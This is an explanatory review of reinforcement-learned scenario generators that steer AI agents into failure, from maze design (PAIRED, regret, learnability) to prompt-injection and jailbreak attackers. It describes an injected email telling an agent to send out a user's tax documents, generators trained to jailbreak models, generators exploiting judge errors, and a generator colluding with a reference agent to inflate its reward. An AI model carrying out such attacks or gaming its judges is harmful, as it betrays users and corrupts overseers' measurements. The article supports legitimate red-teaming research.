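# Learned adversarial scenario generators: training one model to steer an agent into failure

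## What a learned scenario generator does

A learned scenario generator is a model trained to produce situations in which another AI system fails. Developers use these generators to find failures too rare for ordinary tests to reveal, and then train the system to avoid them.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on the company's browser agent. A user asks the agent to summarise their unread emails, and one of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. An agent might ignore this instruction in every form the testers think of, but obey it in one odd phrasing that none of them would write. It would then pass its tests and reach users with the flaw. A learned generator would write thousands of versions of the message, receive a reward for each one that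 worked, and shift its writing towards those.

### Generator, target agent and judge

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a simulated robot, the controller of a car, or a language model with access to an inbox. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, in practice a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one lap of a track or one email task. During an episode the agent receives rewards, which are numbers the designer attaches to outcomes, and their total is called the return. Reinforcement learning runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high return more probable.

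A scenario is everything the target agent encounters in an episode that someone else can set, such as the layout of a maze, a user's message, a web page, or the result of a tool call. The generator that produces it is also an agent, with its own policy and reward. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes how this works for a generator that writes text. Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the generator's episode ends when it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The generator receives its reward only after the finished text has gone to the target agent.

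*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic loop. One language model writes a test question, the target model answers it, and a classifier acts as the judge, deciding whether the answer is harmful. A judge can also be a few lines of code that check whether a reply contains a social security number, or whether a simulated humanoid's head has dropped below a certain height. The generator can learn from the judge's verdict when it receives that verdict as a reward. The target here was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the harm was offensive language. Before reinforcement learning, half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. After it, in the most aggressive setting, the share rose above 40%. These percentages depend on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed one will both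 raise false alarms and miss whole kinds of failure.

Later systems give the generator more feedback than a pass or a fail. OpenAI lets its generator send a draft attack to a simulator, which returns a full record of the target agent's reasoning and actions. The generator can revise the draft and retry several times before committing to a final version. Different papers call the generator an adversary, teacher or attacker, and the target agent a protagonist, student, victim or defender.

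### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

If an agent fails in a fraction ε of the situations it meets, then n independent random episodes show at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 3,000 episodes give a chance of about 26%, so roughly three in four test teams would see no failures. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 episodes, or 3/ε as a rule of thumb. Even then, the developer may have only one example, which is seldom enough to show what went wrong.

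In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay standing. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, which is more than the agent's whole training had used. Random testing also made it hard to compare versions of the agent. Of 50 versions saved at different points in training, 36 never fell during the random evaluation, so the tester had no grounds for choosing among them.

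To address this, they trained a second network to predict, from the humanoid's starting pose, how likely it was to fall. The training data came from earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often. Testing the poses the network rated most dangerous produced a fall after a median of 33 episodes. The network selects from randomly drawn poses instead of creating its own, so it is closely related to a scenario generator but not really one. The method also works only if the earlier versions fall for much the same reasons as the final one.

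Large-scale use turns rare failures into regular ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. If query i has probability p_i of drawing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), which can be close to 1 over many queries even when every p_i is tiny. A system that fails on one query in a million and handles a million queries a day will fail once a day on average. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) extends the point to agents: with a billion users running them continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

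Some failures are rare because they depend on the model's own randomness, so the same input can produce thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. So a scenario that the target agent survives once may still be dangerous, and one verdict from the judge is a noisy measurement of how dangerous it is.

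The same scarcity also makes the agent's own training harder. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain no failure, and updates from those batches can teach the agent nothing about avoiding one. Liu and Feng (2022) generalize this argument in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Training estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network, by averaging over many samples. If only a fraction ρ of the samples carries information about the dangerous event, the rest contribute noise. Under their assumptions, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the informative samples alone, so if ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. The theorem assumes that the size of each sample's contribution is unrelated to whether the event is dangerous, which they think is most plausible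 early in training. They also argue that training only on crashes would not be enough, because the network needs near misses to compare them with.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) concerns methods that train a generator by scoring a group of its attempts against one another. If the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed, they get the same reward and the generator learns nothing. Against a frontier model that resists nearly everything, almost all of an untrained generator's groups contain only failures. A generator is therefore hardest to train against the targets for which it is most needed. The paper uses a curriculum, a staged sequence of training tasks, to get the first successes.

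### How a generator differs from other tests

The most familiar alternative to a learned generator is a fixed test set, which is easy to rerun and lets a developer compare versions of an agent. However, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) observes that collections of known attacks are limited in size, so models trained on them quickly overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. For that reason, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests its defence by using reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model.

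Random variation of the environment, which robotics researchers call domain randomisation, can produce endless scenarios but does not select them for any purpose. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem using mazes. Randomly placed blocks rarely form walls, so an agent trained among them does badly in a real maze. The random layouts also do not get harder as the agent improves. A generator rewarded simply for making the agent score badly makes the mazes too hard instead, because the easiest way to earn its reward is to wall off the goal completely.

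The closest alternative is a search that starts afresh on each case, trying an input, looking at the result and revising the input. A learned generator is instead trained beforehand and stores what it learned in the network's weights. *AutoPI* (2026), which trains nothing and begins each scenario from a standard seed attack, compares the two approaches on attacks against tool-using agents. At the first attempt, the reinforcement-learned attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 42.6% of the scenarios, another attacker prepared in advance broke 31.9%, and the seed alone broke 10.4%. This gap shows the benefit of training, but the comparison leaves out the resources used for training, which *Climbing the Hill* does not report. Against the most robust model, the prepared attackers had no clear advantage. Each broke 5 of 97 scenarios, while the fullest version of the fresh search broke 6, a difference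 too small to mean much. In practice, developers combine the two approaches. OpenAI's trained generator, for example, also searches with the simulator.

A generator does not give a failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that automated red teaming, the systematic automated search for a model's failures, steers its sampling towards inputs that cause failures, so it reveals where and how a model fails but not how often it would fail in use. Importance sampling can partly correct this. If q(x) is the probability that the tester draws scenario x and p(x) is the probability that it arises naturally, the tester weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), and the average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the natural failure rate. Uesato and colleagues did this for the humanoid and needed 34 times fewer episodes than random testing to get an equally reliable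 estimate. The method requires both probabilities, or at least their ratio. These are easy to calculate for starting poses drawn from a distribution the experimenter specified, but nobody has a comparable formula for the emails that strangers will send.

### Two lines of work

Learned generators come from two lines of research. In the older one, researchers who trained agents in simulation wanted a better supply of training environments than they could design by hand. Dennis and colleagues named this problem unsupervised environment design in 2020. The developer supplies an environment with free settings, such as obstacle positions, and an automatic process chooses the settings based on how the agent is doing. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the generator for regret, which is roughly the gap between what an agent could have scored in an environment and what the target agent did score.

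The other line began in 2022 with Perez and colleagues and was more defensive, aiming to find harmful behaviour in a chatbot before its users did. Earlier attacks on language models had mostly altered existing inputs, often into gibberish, but Perez and colleagues wanted fluent questions that a user might ask. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls theirs the seminal work on using reinforcement learning for this purpose, and adds methods for making the questions more varied. The two lines meet in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers both adversarial training environments for game-playing agents and adversarial prompts for language models, although it uses evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning for the prompts.

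Once language models began to browse the web and operate software, red-teaming research began to target agents. By December 2025 OpenAI was training a generator against its own browser agent and using the attacks it found to retrain that agent. In 2026 the company published GPT-Red, a much larger effort of the same kind. These generators mostly look for two kinds of failure, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn it from its user's task. Wallace and colleagues call this the indirect form, and they also count a direct form, in which a user's own message tries to override the instructions of the developer who built the application. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give help that its developer has trained it to refuse, for instance by rewording the request or wrapping it in role-play.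 The user is the victim of an indirect injection but the attacker in a jailbreak.

Both lines share some difficulties. Generators tend to repeat a few strategies that work. For example, 78% of the questions from Perez and colleagues' most successful generator contained the word "invisible". Generators also tend to produce scenarios that could not occur, such as the maze with no path to its goal or an attack that rewrites parts of a system no outsider can reach. Training the target agent on the failures can teach it to recognise only those attacks, or make it worse at its ordinary work.

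## Defining the failure and the generator's reward

Before training, the developer decides what counts as a failure and how to reward the generator for causing one. Many of these difficulties start with those two decisions. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to maximize whatever reward the developer specifies, so a small mistake in either decision has a larger effect as the generator improves.

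### Program checks and language-model judges

The simplest judge is a program that inspects the state of the environment when the episode ends. For an email agent, it can compare the addresses in the outbox with those the user approved. For a shopping agent, it can look for payments the user never ordered. Such a check takes almost no compute and returns the same result every time, however persuasive the scenario. But it covers only the failures the developer thought to write down, and it misses harm that leaves no trace in the final state, as when an agent sends a file out and then deletes the record of sending it.

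Program checks can raise false alarms too. A program that looks for nine digits in the pattern of a social security number will flag a number the target model invented as well as one it leaked. Developers can avoid this by planting a unique, made-up string in the confidential file, so that its appearance anywhere else proves a leak. An agent may also send the wrong file without any help from a generator, so developers need to check whether the scenario caused the failure by rerunning the task without the adversarial content.

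Other failures, such as giving real help with a crime or misleading the user, depend on the meaning of the text, so a program can't measure them directly. Developers instead give a language model the transcript and a written standard and ask it for a verdict or a score. This covers far more kinds of failure, but the verdict depends on wording, much of which the generator controls.

### How a generator exploits the judge's errors

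Suppose the target agent fails in 0.1% of scenarios, and the judge catches every real failure but also flags 1% of the safe episodes. Out of 10,000 scenarios, about 10 are real failures and about 100 are false alarms. About ten of every eleven failures the judge reports are therefore false, even though it classifies 99% of episodes correctly. False alarms make up a smaller share of the reports when the agent fails more often. With a true failure rate of 10%, the same judge reports 1,000 real failures and 90 false ones. The problem is therefore most severe with robust agents, which also give a generator the fewest real successes to learn from.

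False alarms that fall at random slow the generator down without misleading it. A scenario that causes a real failure with probability f would get an average reward of f + 0.01(1 − f), so the generator would still do best by raising f. However, language models err more on some kinds of text than on others. A judge with an average false-alarm rate of 1% can wrongly flag 60% of one kind of reply, such as a lurid story with no usable information, if one scenario in sixty draws that kind of reply. A generator that finds such stories early gets an average reward of 0.6 per attempt for them and almost nothing for anything else it tries. The judge's measured attack success rate per attempt then climbs towards 60% while the real failure rate stays the same. Missed failures distort the search in the other direction, because a generator that gets no reward for a kind of failure stops producing it.

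Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent, because the generator's training searches for scenarios where both err, and two language models with similar training probably share some blind spots. With independent errors, two judges with 1% error rates would together pass about one false alarm in 10,000 scenarios. False alarms also do harm later, because the developer may train the target agent to avoid safe behaviour.

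Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, dealt with one form of this problem while training a generator to write jailbreaks. The generator receives a harmful request and rewrites it so that the target, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, will answer. An easy way to get an answer is to rewrite the harm out of the request, which they call intent drift. Their reward is a product of two scores:

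R = S × I, where S = (1 − r)(s + c)/2

Here r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise. The values s and c, both between 0 and 1, measure how specific the harmful information is and how convincing the reply is. A separate judge model produces the score I by comparing the reply with the request as it was before the generator changed it. The generator therefore gets no reward for a refusal and very little for a fluent answer to a different question.

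Markasserithodi and colleagues multiply the two scores, which penalizes intent drift more than averaging would. A drifted rewrite with S = 1.0 and I = 0.1 averages 0.55, while a faithful one with 0.5 for both averages 0.5, so a generator rewarded with the average would learn to drift. Multiplying gives 0.1 and 0.25, so the faithful rewrite scores higher. The trained generator succeeded less often than two established attack methods, but its successes were more convincing and more specific. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute some of the other methods' higher counts to intent drift. They prefer a graded score to a plain attack success rate because the plain rate counts vague, useless answers as full successes.

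The evidence that the second judge is reliable is moderate. Three of the paper's authors scored 100 pairs of requests and replies, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.841 with the average human score. The humans agreed moderately in two of the three pairings (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.467 and 0.484) and better in the third (0.702). The replies were a mixture of ordinary model output, human-written answers and synthetic jailbreaks. A good score on that sample does not show how often the judge errs on the scenarios that a generator tends to produce after long training against the judge.

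### Four rewards for choosing scenarios

Even with a perfect judge, the developer still has to choose which scenarios the generator should look for. To compare the options, we can use Dennis and colleagues' definition of an environment with free parameters. The developer fixes the agent's possible actions, what it can observe and how it earns reward, and leaves other features open. θ is one setting of the open features, and Θ is the set of all allowed settings. In an email task, θ could be the text of a stranger's message and Θ every message the stranger could send. Each θ gives one scenario, and U_θ(π) is the average return of an agent with policy π in that scenario.

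Under random variation, every scenario earns the generator the same constant, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. A minimax generator earns more the lower the agent's return. A regret generator earns the gap between the best possible return and the agent's:

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

where π*_θ is the best policy for that scenario. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the scenario. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The table applies all four to three scenarios, of which C is impossible. For learnability, it treats the agent's return as its success rate.

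| Scenario | Best possible return | Agent's return | Random variation | Minimax (minus the agent's return) | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | same for all | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | same for all | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0 | same for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax picks C, while regret and learnability both pick B.

Picking C wastes the episode because every action there leads to a return of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Dennis and colleagues showed this with a simulated hopping robot. A minimax generator could apply forces to the robot's joints, and the limit on those forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength the generator could make the task unsolvable, and it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. A generator rewarded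 for regret instead kept the task feasible without anyone tuning the limit.

In safety training, impossible scenarios can also teach an agent to decline every task. Suppose it earns 1 for finishing a task safely, −1 for causing harm and 0 for declining. If every attempt causes harm in a fraction q of the scenarios, and the agent cannot tell these from the rest, then attempting the task earns at most (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average. If q is above one half, the agent does better by declining everything, including harmless tasks.

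The minimax rule can favour giving up even when impossible scenarios do not dominate. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 0 in each of two scenarios. Another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where no policy can succeed. Minimax compares the worst cases, 0 and −1, and picks the policy that never succeeds. The first policy's largest regret is 100, in the first scenario, and the second policy's is only 1, in the second scenario, so minimizing the largest regret picks the policy that succeeds where success is possible.

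Random variation has the opposite fault, because a good average can hide a rare failure. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with five scenarios and six policies. One policy earns 75 in every scenario. Each of the other five earns 100 in four scenarios and fails completely in the remaining one, which differs for each policy. If the scenarios are equally likely, the unreliable policies average 80, so training favours them over the reliable one. Changing the odds does not help, because the expected scores of the five unreliable policies still average 80, so at least one of them always beats 75.

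When the agent earns more for finishing sooner, regret is also highest on the easiest scenario the agent still fails, so a generator rewarded with regret must move to harder scenarios as the agent improves. In the maze experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, a maze that the best policy solves in 10 steps has a best return of 0.964, and one that takes 200 steps has a best return of 0.28. If the agent solves neither, the easy maze gives the higher regret. In practice nobody knows the best possible return, so methods estimate it, for example from a reference agent's score.

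Minimax and regret rank scenarios the same way when full success is possible in every scenario. The best return is then always the same number c, so regret is c − U_θ(π), and the scenario with the lowest return also has the highest regret. Most jailbreak and prompt-injection generators are close to this case, because a model can always refuse a harmful request or ignore a stranger's instructions and carry on with its task. Rewarding the generator for each failure is then a reasonable form of regret, provided that the generator cannot remove the safe response, for instance by rewriting the user's request.

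### The minimax-regret guarantee

Regret also comes with a theoretical guarantee. Treat training as a game in which the generator earns the agent's regret and the agent loses the same amount. A Nash equilibrium is a point where neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. Dennis and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the agent has a policy that minimises its worst-case regret:

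π ∈ argmin over π′ of ( max over θ in Θ of Regret_θ(π′) )

This means that no scenario in Θ costs the agent more than the smallest worst-case regret that any policy could achieve.

A stronger result holds for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Let C be the gap between the worst successful return and the best failing one. Suppose that returns vary by less than C among successes and among failures, and that some policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible. That policy's regret is always below C, because its return differs from the best policy's only by the variation within successes or within failures. A policy that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret of at least C there. The minimax-regret policy therefore never fails where success is possible.

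The proofs assume that the generator earns the true regret. When a reference agent stands in for the best policy, the result also requires that agent and the generator to be playing their best joint response to the target. Otherwise, an equilibrium shows only that the target does at least as well as the reference agent in every scenario, which means little if the reference agent is weak. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) also restricts its proofs to finite, discrete environments, and notes that an equilibrium always exists in a finite game but that nothing ensures training reaches it. The guarantee covers only the scenarios in Θ, so it excludes any type of message the developer left out. An agent with low regret may also cause great harm in a scenario where every other policy would have done the same.

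### When regret stops teaching

Beukman and colleagues show that training can stall even when the guarantee holds. Their example uses two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. A policy given the maze's identity would always earn 1, but an agent that cannot tell the mazes apart can only guess, which earns 0 on average. Its regret is therefore 1.0, and training cannot lower it. In ordinary mazes in the same environment, the agent can earn at most 0.9, so its regret is never above 0.9, although it could still learn to solve them.

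A generator rewarded for regret will choose each of the two T-shaped mazes half the time and never choose the ordinary ones. The agent then meets the minimax-regret standard but may still be unable to solve an ordinary maze. An email agent could have the same problem if a manager and an impostor could send identical messages asking for the same file. Without other information, no policy can respond correctly to both, and the generator could train the agent only on such pairs.

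To test this, Beukman and colleagues gave a standard method the exact regret, to rule out poor estimates as the cause. The method stores high-regret scenarios and trains the agent on them. In the maze environment, it trained almost entirely on the T-shaped mazes and did badly on held-out ordinary ones. In another experiment, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64, and the generator chose whether to show it the answer. A correct pull earned 1 and a wrong one −1, or 10 and −10 when the answer was hidden. An agent that guesses with the answer hidden has a regret of about 19.7, whereas the largest possible regret with the answer visible is 2. The generator therefore hid the answer, and the agent never learned to pull the correct lever when the answer was visible.

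Their remedy, ReMiDi, repeats the game in rounds. The first round is the ordinary regret game, and in each later round the generator may choose only scenarios it has not yet used. The agent keeps its existing behaviour in any situation that could have arisen in an earlier round, so it can learn only where its observations show that the scenario is new. Each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee, and the worst regret on the unused scenarios can only fall or stay the same. With ReMiDi, the agent chose the correct lever every time the answer was visible and did as well as the standard method when it was hidden. On four simulated walking robots with a similar trap, ReMiDi's average returns were between 193 and 344, compared with −50 to 126 for the standard method.

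Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain regret that training cannot remove, and they say stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is partly because one policy could often do well in every scenario, and partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. ReMiDi also has to check whether a given sequence of observations could have occurred in the earlier scenarios. This can be computed in a small maze, but it would be much harder for an agent that reads free text.

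### The case for learnability

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives three justifications for learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a scenario. First, p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. Second, an earlier paper proved that, in two simple settings, choosing scenarios by this score gives the greatest immediate gain in the agent's training objective. Third, p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

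Rutherford and colleagues object mostly to how researchers estimate regret. For a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range sensor, they collected 2,500 layouts spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1 and calculated the two most common regret estimates for each layout. One estimate had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it ranked layouts the agent had already mastered alongside useful ones. Both depend on the agent's own predictions of its future reward, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect are poor when the agent sees little of its surroundings.

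By default, their alternative runs the agent on 5,000 random layouts, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each training batch from these and half at random. It rebuilds the set of 1,000 every 50 training updates. They then tested each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable layouts, picked out the layouts where it did worst, and ran it on those again. All the methods had similar average success in the single-robot task. On the worst layouts, training by learnability did better than random variation and two established regret-based methods.

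The same experiment also supports regret. When Rutherford and colleagues used 1 − p as the score and drew only solvable layouts, which comes close to true regret, the results matched those of learnability. When they allowed unsolvable layouts, the 1 − p score did badly because it ranked those layouts highest. This score works if something else rules out impossible scenarios, while learnability rules them out itself by scoring them zero.

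Learnability can still be high when an agent succeeds by luck and has nothing left to learn. An agent that guesses in the two T-shaped mazes succeeds half the time in each, so both mazes get the highest possible score, 0.25. Learnability would work better on the lever game, where a success rate of 1 in 64 gives a score of only about 0.015. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which selects reasoning problems for a language model to train on, describes a related error that can occur when a second model predicts the success rate. If the predictor cannot tell very easy questions from very hard ones, it predicts about one half for both. If half the questions have a success rate of 0.99 and half 0.01, their true learnability is about 0.01, but the learnability calculated from the prediction is 0.25. *Goldilocks RL* instead trains its predictor on how much the rewards vary across several attempts at the same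 question.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used learnability to choose training levels, citing Rutherford and colleagues' results as the reason. The score p(1 − p) applies only to deterministic tasks with a pass-or-fail outcome. For tasks with graded outcomes, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the rewards from repeated attempts at the same scenario, though they did not test this.

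Other researchers have tried to improve the estimates of regret instead. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) agrees that the common estimates favour scenarios the agent already solves, but argues that measuring a success rate accurately takes many more runs. With ten runs at a true success rate of one half, the typical error in the measured rate is about 0.16. If the agent fails once in a thousand runs, ten runs will usually show no failure and give a learnability of zero. Extra runs take little time in a fast simulator, but they may take a lot for a language-model agent whose episodes each last minutes. The paper proposes an estimate that needs fewer runs and sets the score to zero for scenarios that appear unsolvable. An unsolvable scenario has a success rate of 0%, but a solvable one that the agent has not yet solved can look the same.

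*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the most direct safety argument for regret. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns a substitute goal that gives the right behaviour in most training scenarios. In a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the corner, an agent may learn to go to the corner. Only the few scenarios with the cheese elsewhere separate the two goals, and an agent that follows the wrong one has high regret there. The regret-based methods selected these scenarios more often than random sampling did in all but one combination of regret estimate and environment. In the cheese maze, agents trained with any of these methods avoided the wrong goal even when only 1% of the underlying scenarios separated the two. Agents trained on randomly sampled scenarios learned the wrong goal at frequencies where those trained with the regret-based methods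 did not.

Whether learnability is a good reward for the generator depends on whether the developer wants to find failures or train on them. When the agent's success rate p is above one half and success is always possible, 1 − p and the learnability p(1 − p) rank scenarios in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters for uncommon failures. They differ when the agent usually fails. An attack that works every time has a learnability of zero, although it is the failure a developer would most want to know about.

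Markasserithodi and colleagues ran into this case when they trained their target model on successful jailbreaks. The model complied in most of its responses to each one, so reinforcement learning had few differences in reward to learn from. It still raised the refusal rate on these jailbreaks from 0% to 48%. They then trained the model directly on examples of good refusals, which does not depend on the model producing a good refusal by chance during training.

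## Training a generator that builds environments

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the regret-based method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a second agent and uses its score as a substitute for the best possible return, because that return is usually unknown. The protagonist is the target agent, and the antagonist is the second agent, which serves as the reference.

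### One round of PAIRED

All three networks start with random weights. Each round of training then has four steps.

1. The generator chooses θ, the settings of the environment, such as the positions of the walls in a maze.
2. The target agent and the reference agent each play that environment several times, separately.
3. The program estimates regret as the reference agent's best return minus the target agent's average return.
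4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The generator and the reference agent receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the target agent receives its negative.

Suppose the reference agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 in three attempts at a maze, and the target agent scores 0.3, 0 and 0. The estimated regret is the reference agent's best score minus the target agent's average, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the update makes the generator more likely to build similar mazes. The generator's reward is zero for a maze with no path to the goal, and almost zero for one that both agents solve quickly.

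Using the reference agent's best attempt brings the estimate closer to true regret, because that attempt is nearer to what a perfect policy would score. But the best attempt may also be lucky. If both agents succeed half the time and each makes four attempts, the reference agent succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimate averages about 0.44 even though the agents are equally good. That is close to the true regret if a better policy could always succeed, but it overstates regret if the outcome depends on chance that no policy can remove.

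In step 4, the target agent could instead learn from its own return. Its actions do not affect the reference agent's score, so within any one scenario, maximising return and minimising regret favour the same policy. Dennis and colleagues tried both. Agents that learned from their own return came to solve more complex mazes, which the researchers attribute to the noise that the other agent's score adds to the regret. However, the agents in the main transfer tests learned from regret, because those settings did best on a separate set of validation mazes.

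### The maze and robot experiments

The mazes were grids with 169 free cells. The generator saw the whole grid and placed the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 walls, one per step. It received a new random vector in each episode so it could build different mazes. The two agents saw only a 5 × 5 patch of cells, so they needed memory to explore.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random placement, a minimax generator, and a minimax version that drew its generators and agents from small populations. PAIRED's generator began with few walls and short paths and gradually lengthened the paths as the agents improved. The mazes that agents trained with either minimax method could solve stayed about as simple as those solved by agents trained with random placement.

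The agents then attempted mazes that none of them had trained on. Each method had 50 trials per maze, ten for each of five training runs. On a spiral labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, the minimax agents in 10%, and the randomly trained agents in none. On a branching maze full of dead ends, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials (nine of 50), and the other agents in none.

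PAIRED's reported advantage over random wall placement has not held up well. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the original random baseline placed only 25 walls, while PAIRED's generator could place 50. When they gave both methods 50 walls, PAIRED did worse than random placement, because 50 randomly placed walls often form structures complex enough to learn from. They therefore ran their main comparison with 25 walls for every method. Over eight test mazes, random placement averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PAIRED averaged 0.2. They trained for 250 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the original work, which may have hurt PAIRED more than the simpler methods.

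Dennis and colleagues also tested their trained agents on the simulated hopping robot, with mass and friction values not used in training. The PAIRED agents coped with the changes better than the minimax agents, which did poorly. The experiment compared PAIRED only with an unconstrained minimax generator, not with random forces, so it does not show that the robot needed a learned generator.

### Why PAIRED often fails

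The reference agent is also learning, so its score can be far below the best possible one. If neither agent can solve a maze that a good policy would solve, the estimated regret is zero. The generator then gets no reward for building similar mazes, and the target agent never practises on them. Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the reference score by using the best-performing agent in a group, testing groups of two and larger groups. Both versions beat random placement and minimax on the difficult test mazes but did worse than the original method. They suggest that this is because the reference agent no longer had a fixed identity, so the generator could not coordinate with it as the minimax-regret guarantee assumes.

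The generator is also hard to train. In the maze, it makes up to 52 choices before it receives a single reward, which does not show which wall made the maze difficult. This is the credit-assignment problem in reinforcement learning, and it gets worse with every additional choice. The two agents also keep changing, so a maze that received a high reward earlier in training may receive none later.

Even the format of the generator's actions can prevent it from learning. Dennis and colleagues tried a second format in which the generator went through all 169 cells in order and placed the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each one. The longest paths that the resulting agents could solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the original format. According to them, an untrained generator using the second format mostly builds impossible mazes, where both agents score zero, so the generator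 never gets a first reward to learn from.

Training can also fail because the generator and the reference agent collude. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, describes an attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot. The generator could change the resistance in the robot's joints during an episode. Training did not work because the generator appeared to tell the two agents apart. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the target agent and made the task easier for the reference agent. This widened the gap between their scores, which earned both the generator and the reference agent more reward.

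The estimated regret then no longer measured anything useful, because the two agents were playing in different environments. Dharna and colleagues did not fully establish how the generator identified the agents, but they suggest that the agents may have begun to move through different positions, so the generator could identify each one from the robot's current state. The reference agent might also have learned to return to positions that let the generator identify it.

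It is hard to rule out collusion through reward alone, because PAIRED needs the generator and the antagonist to cooperate in finding scenarios where the target agent does worse than it could. Collusion raises the same score through scenarios that are not equally hard for both agents. It is safer to limit what the generator can observe. In the hopping-robot experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the generator saw only the time step and applied the same forces to both agents, so it could not treat them differently. A maze is also safe in this respect because the generator finishes it before either agent moves. The risk returns when a scenario reacts to the agent, as a simulated customer does when it answers the agent's messages.

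PAIRED can also fail without any unequal treatment, as it did in a car-racing game that Jiang and colleagues adapted. The generator drew a closed track by placing 12 control points, and the agents drove around it using only images of the road. The generator found simple tracks on which the reference agent happened to do better than the target agent, and the target agent learned a driving style that did badly even on those. The gap in scores stayed large, so the generator had no incentive to build harder tracks, and its tracks became simpler over time. By the end of training, the target agent could no longer drive the game's original, easier tracks.

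### Replaying random scenarios instead

Prioritized Level Replay, the main alternative to PAIRED, has no trained generator. Jiang and two co-authors had introduced it earlier in 2021. It draws environments, which researchers call levels, at random, scores each one by how much the agent seems able to learn from it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a fixed-size store. At each episode, the program either replays a level from the store, with a set probability, or draws a new random one.

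The probability of replaying level i is a mixture of two parts:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i)

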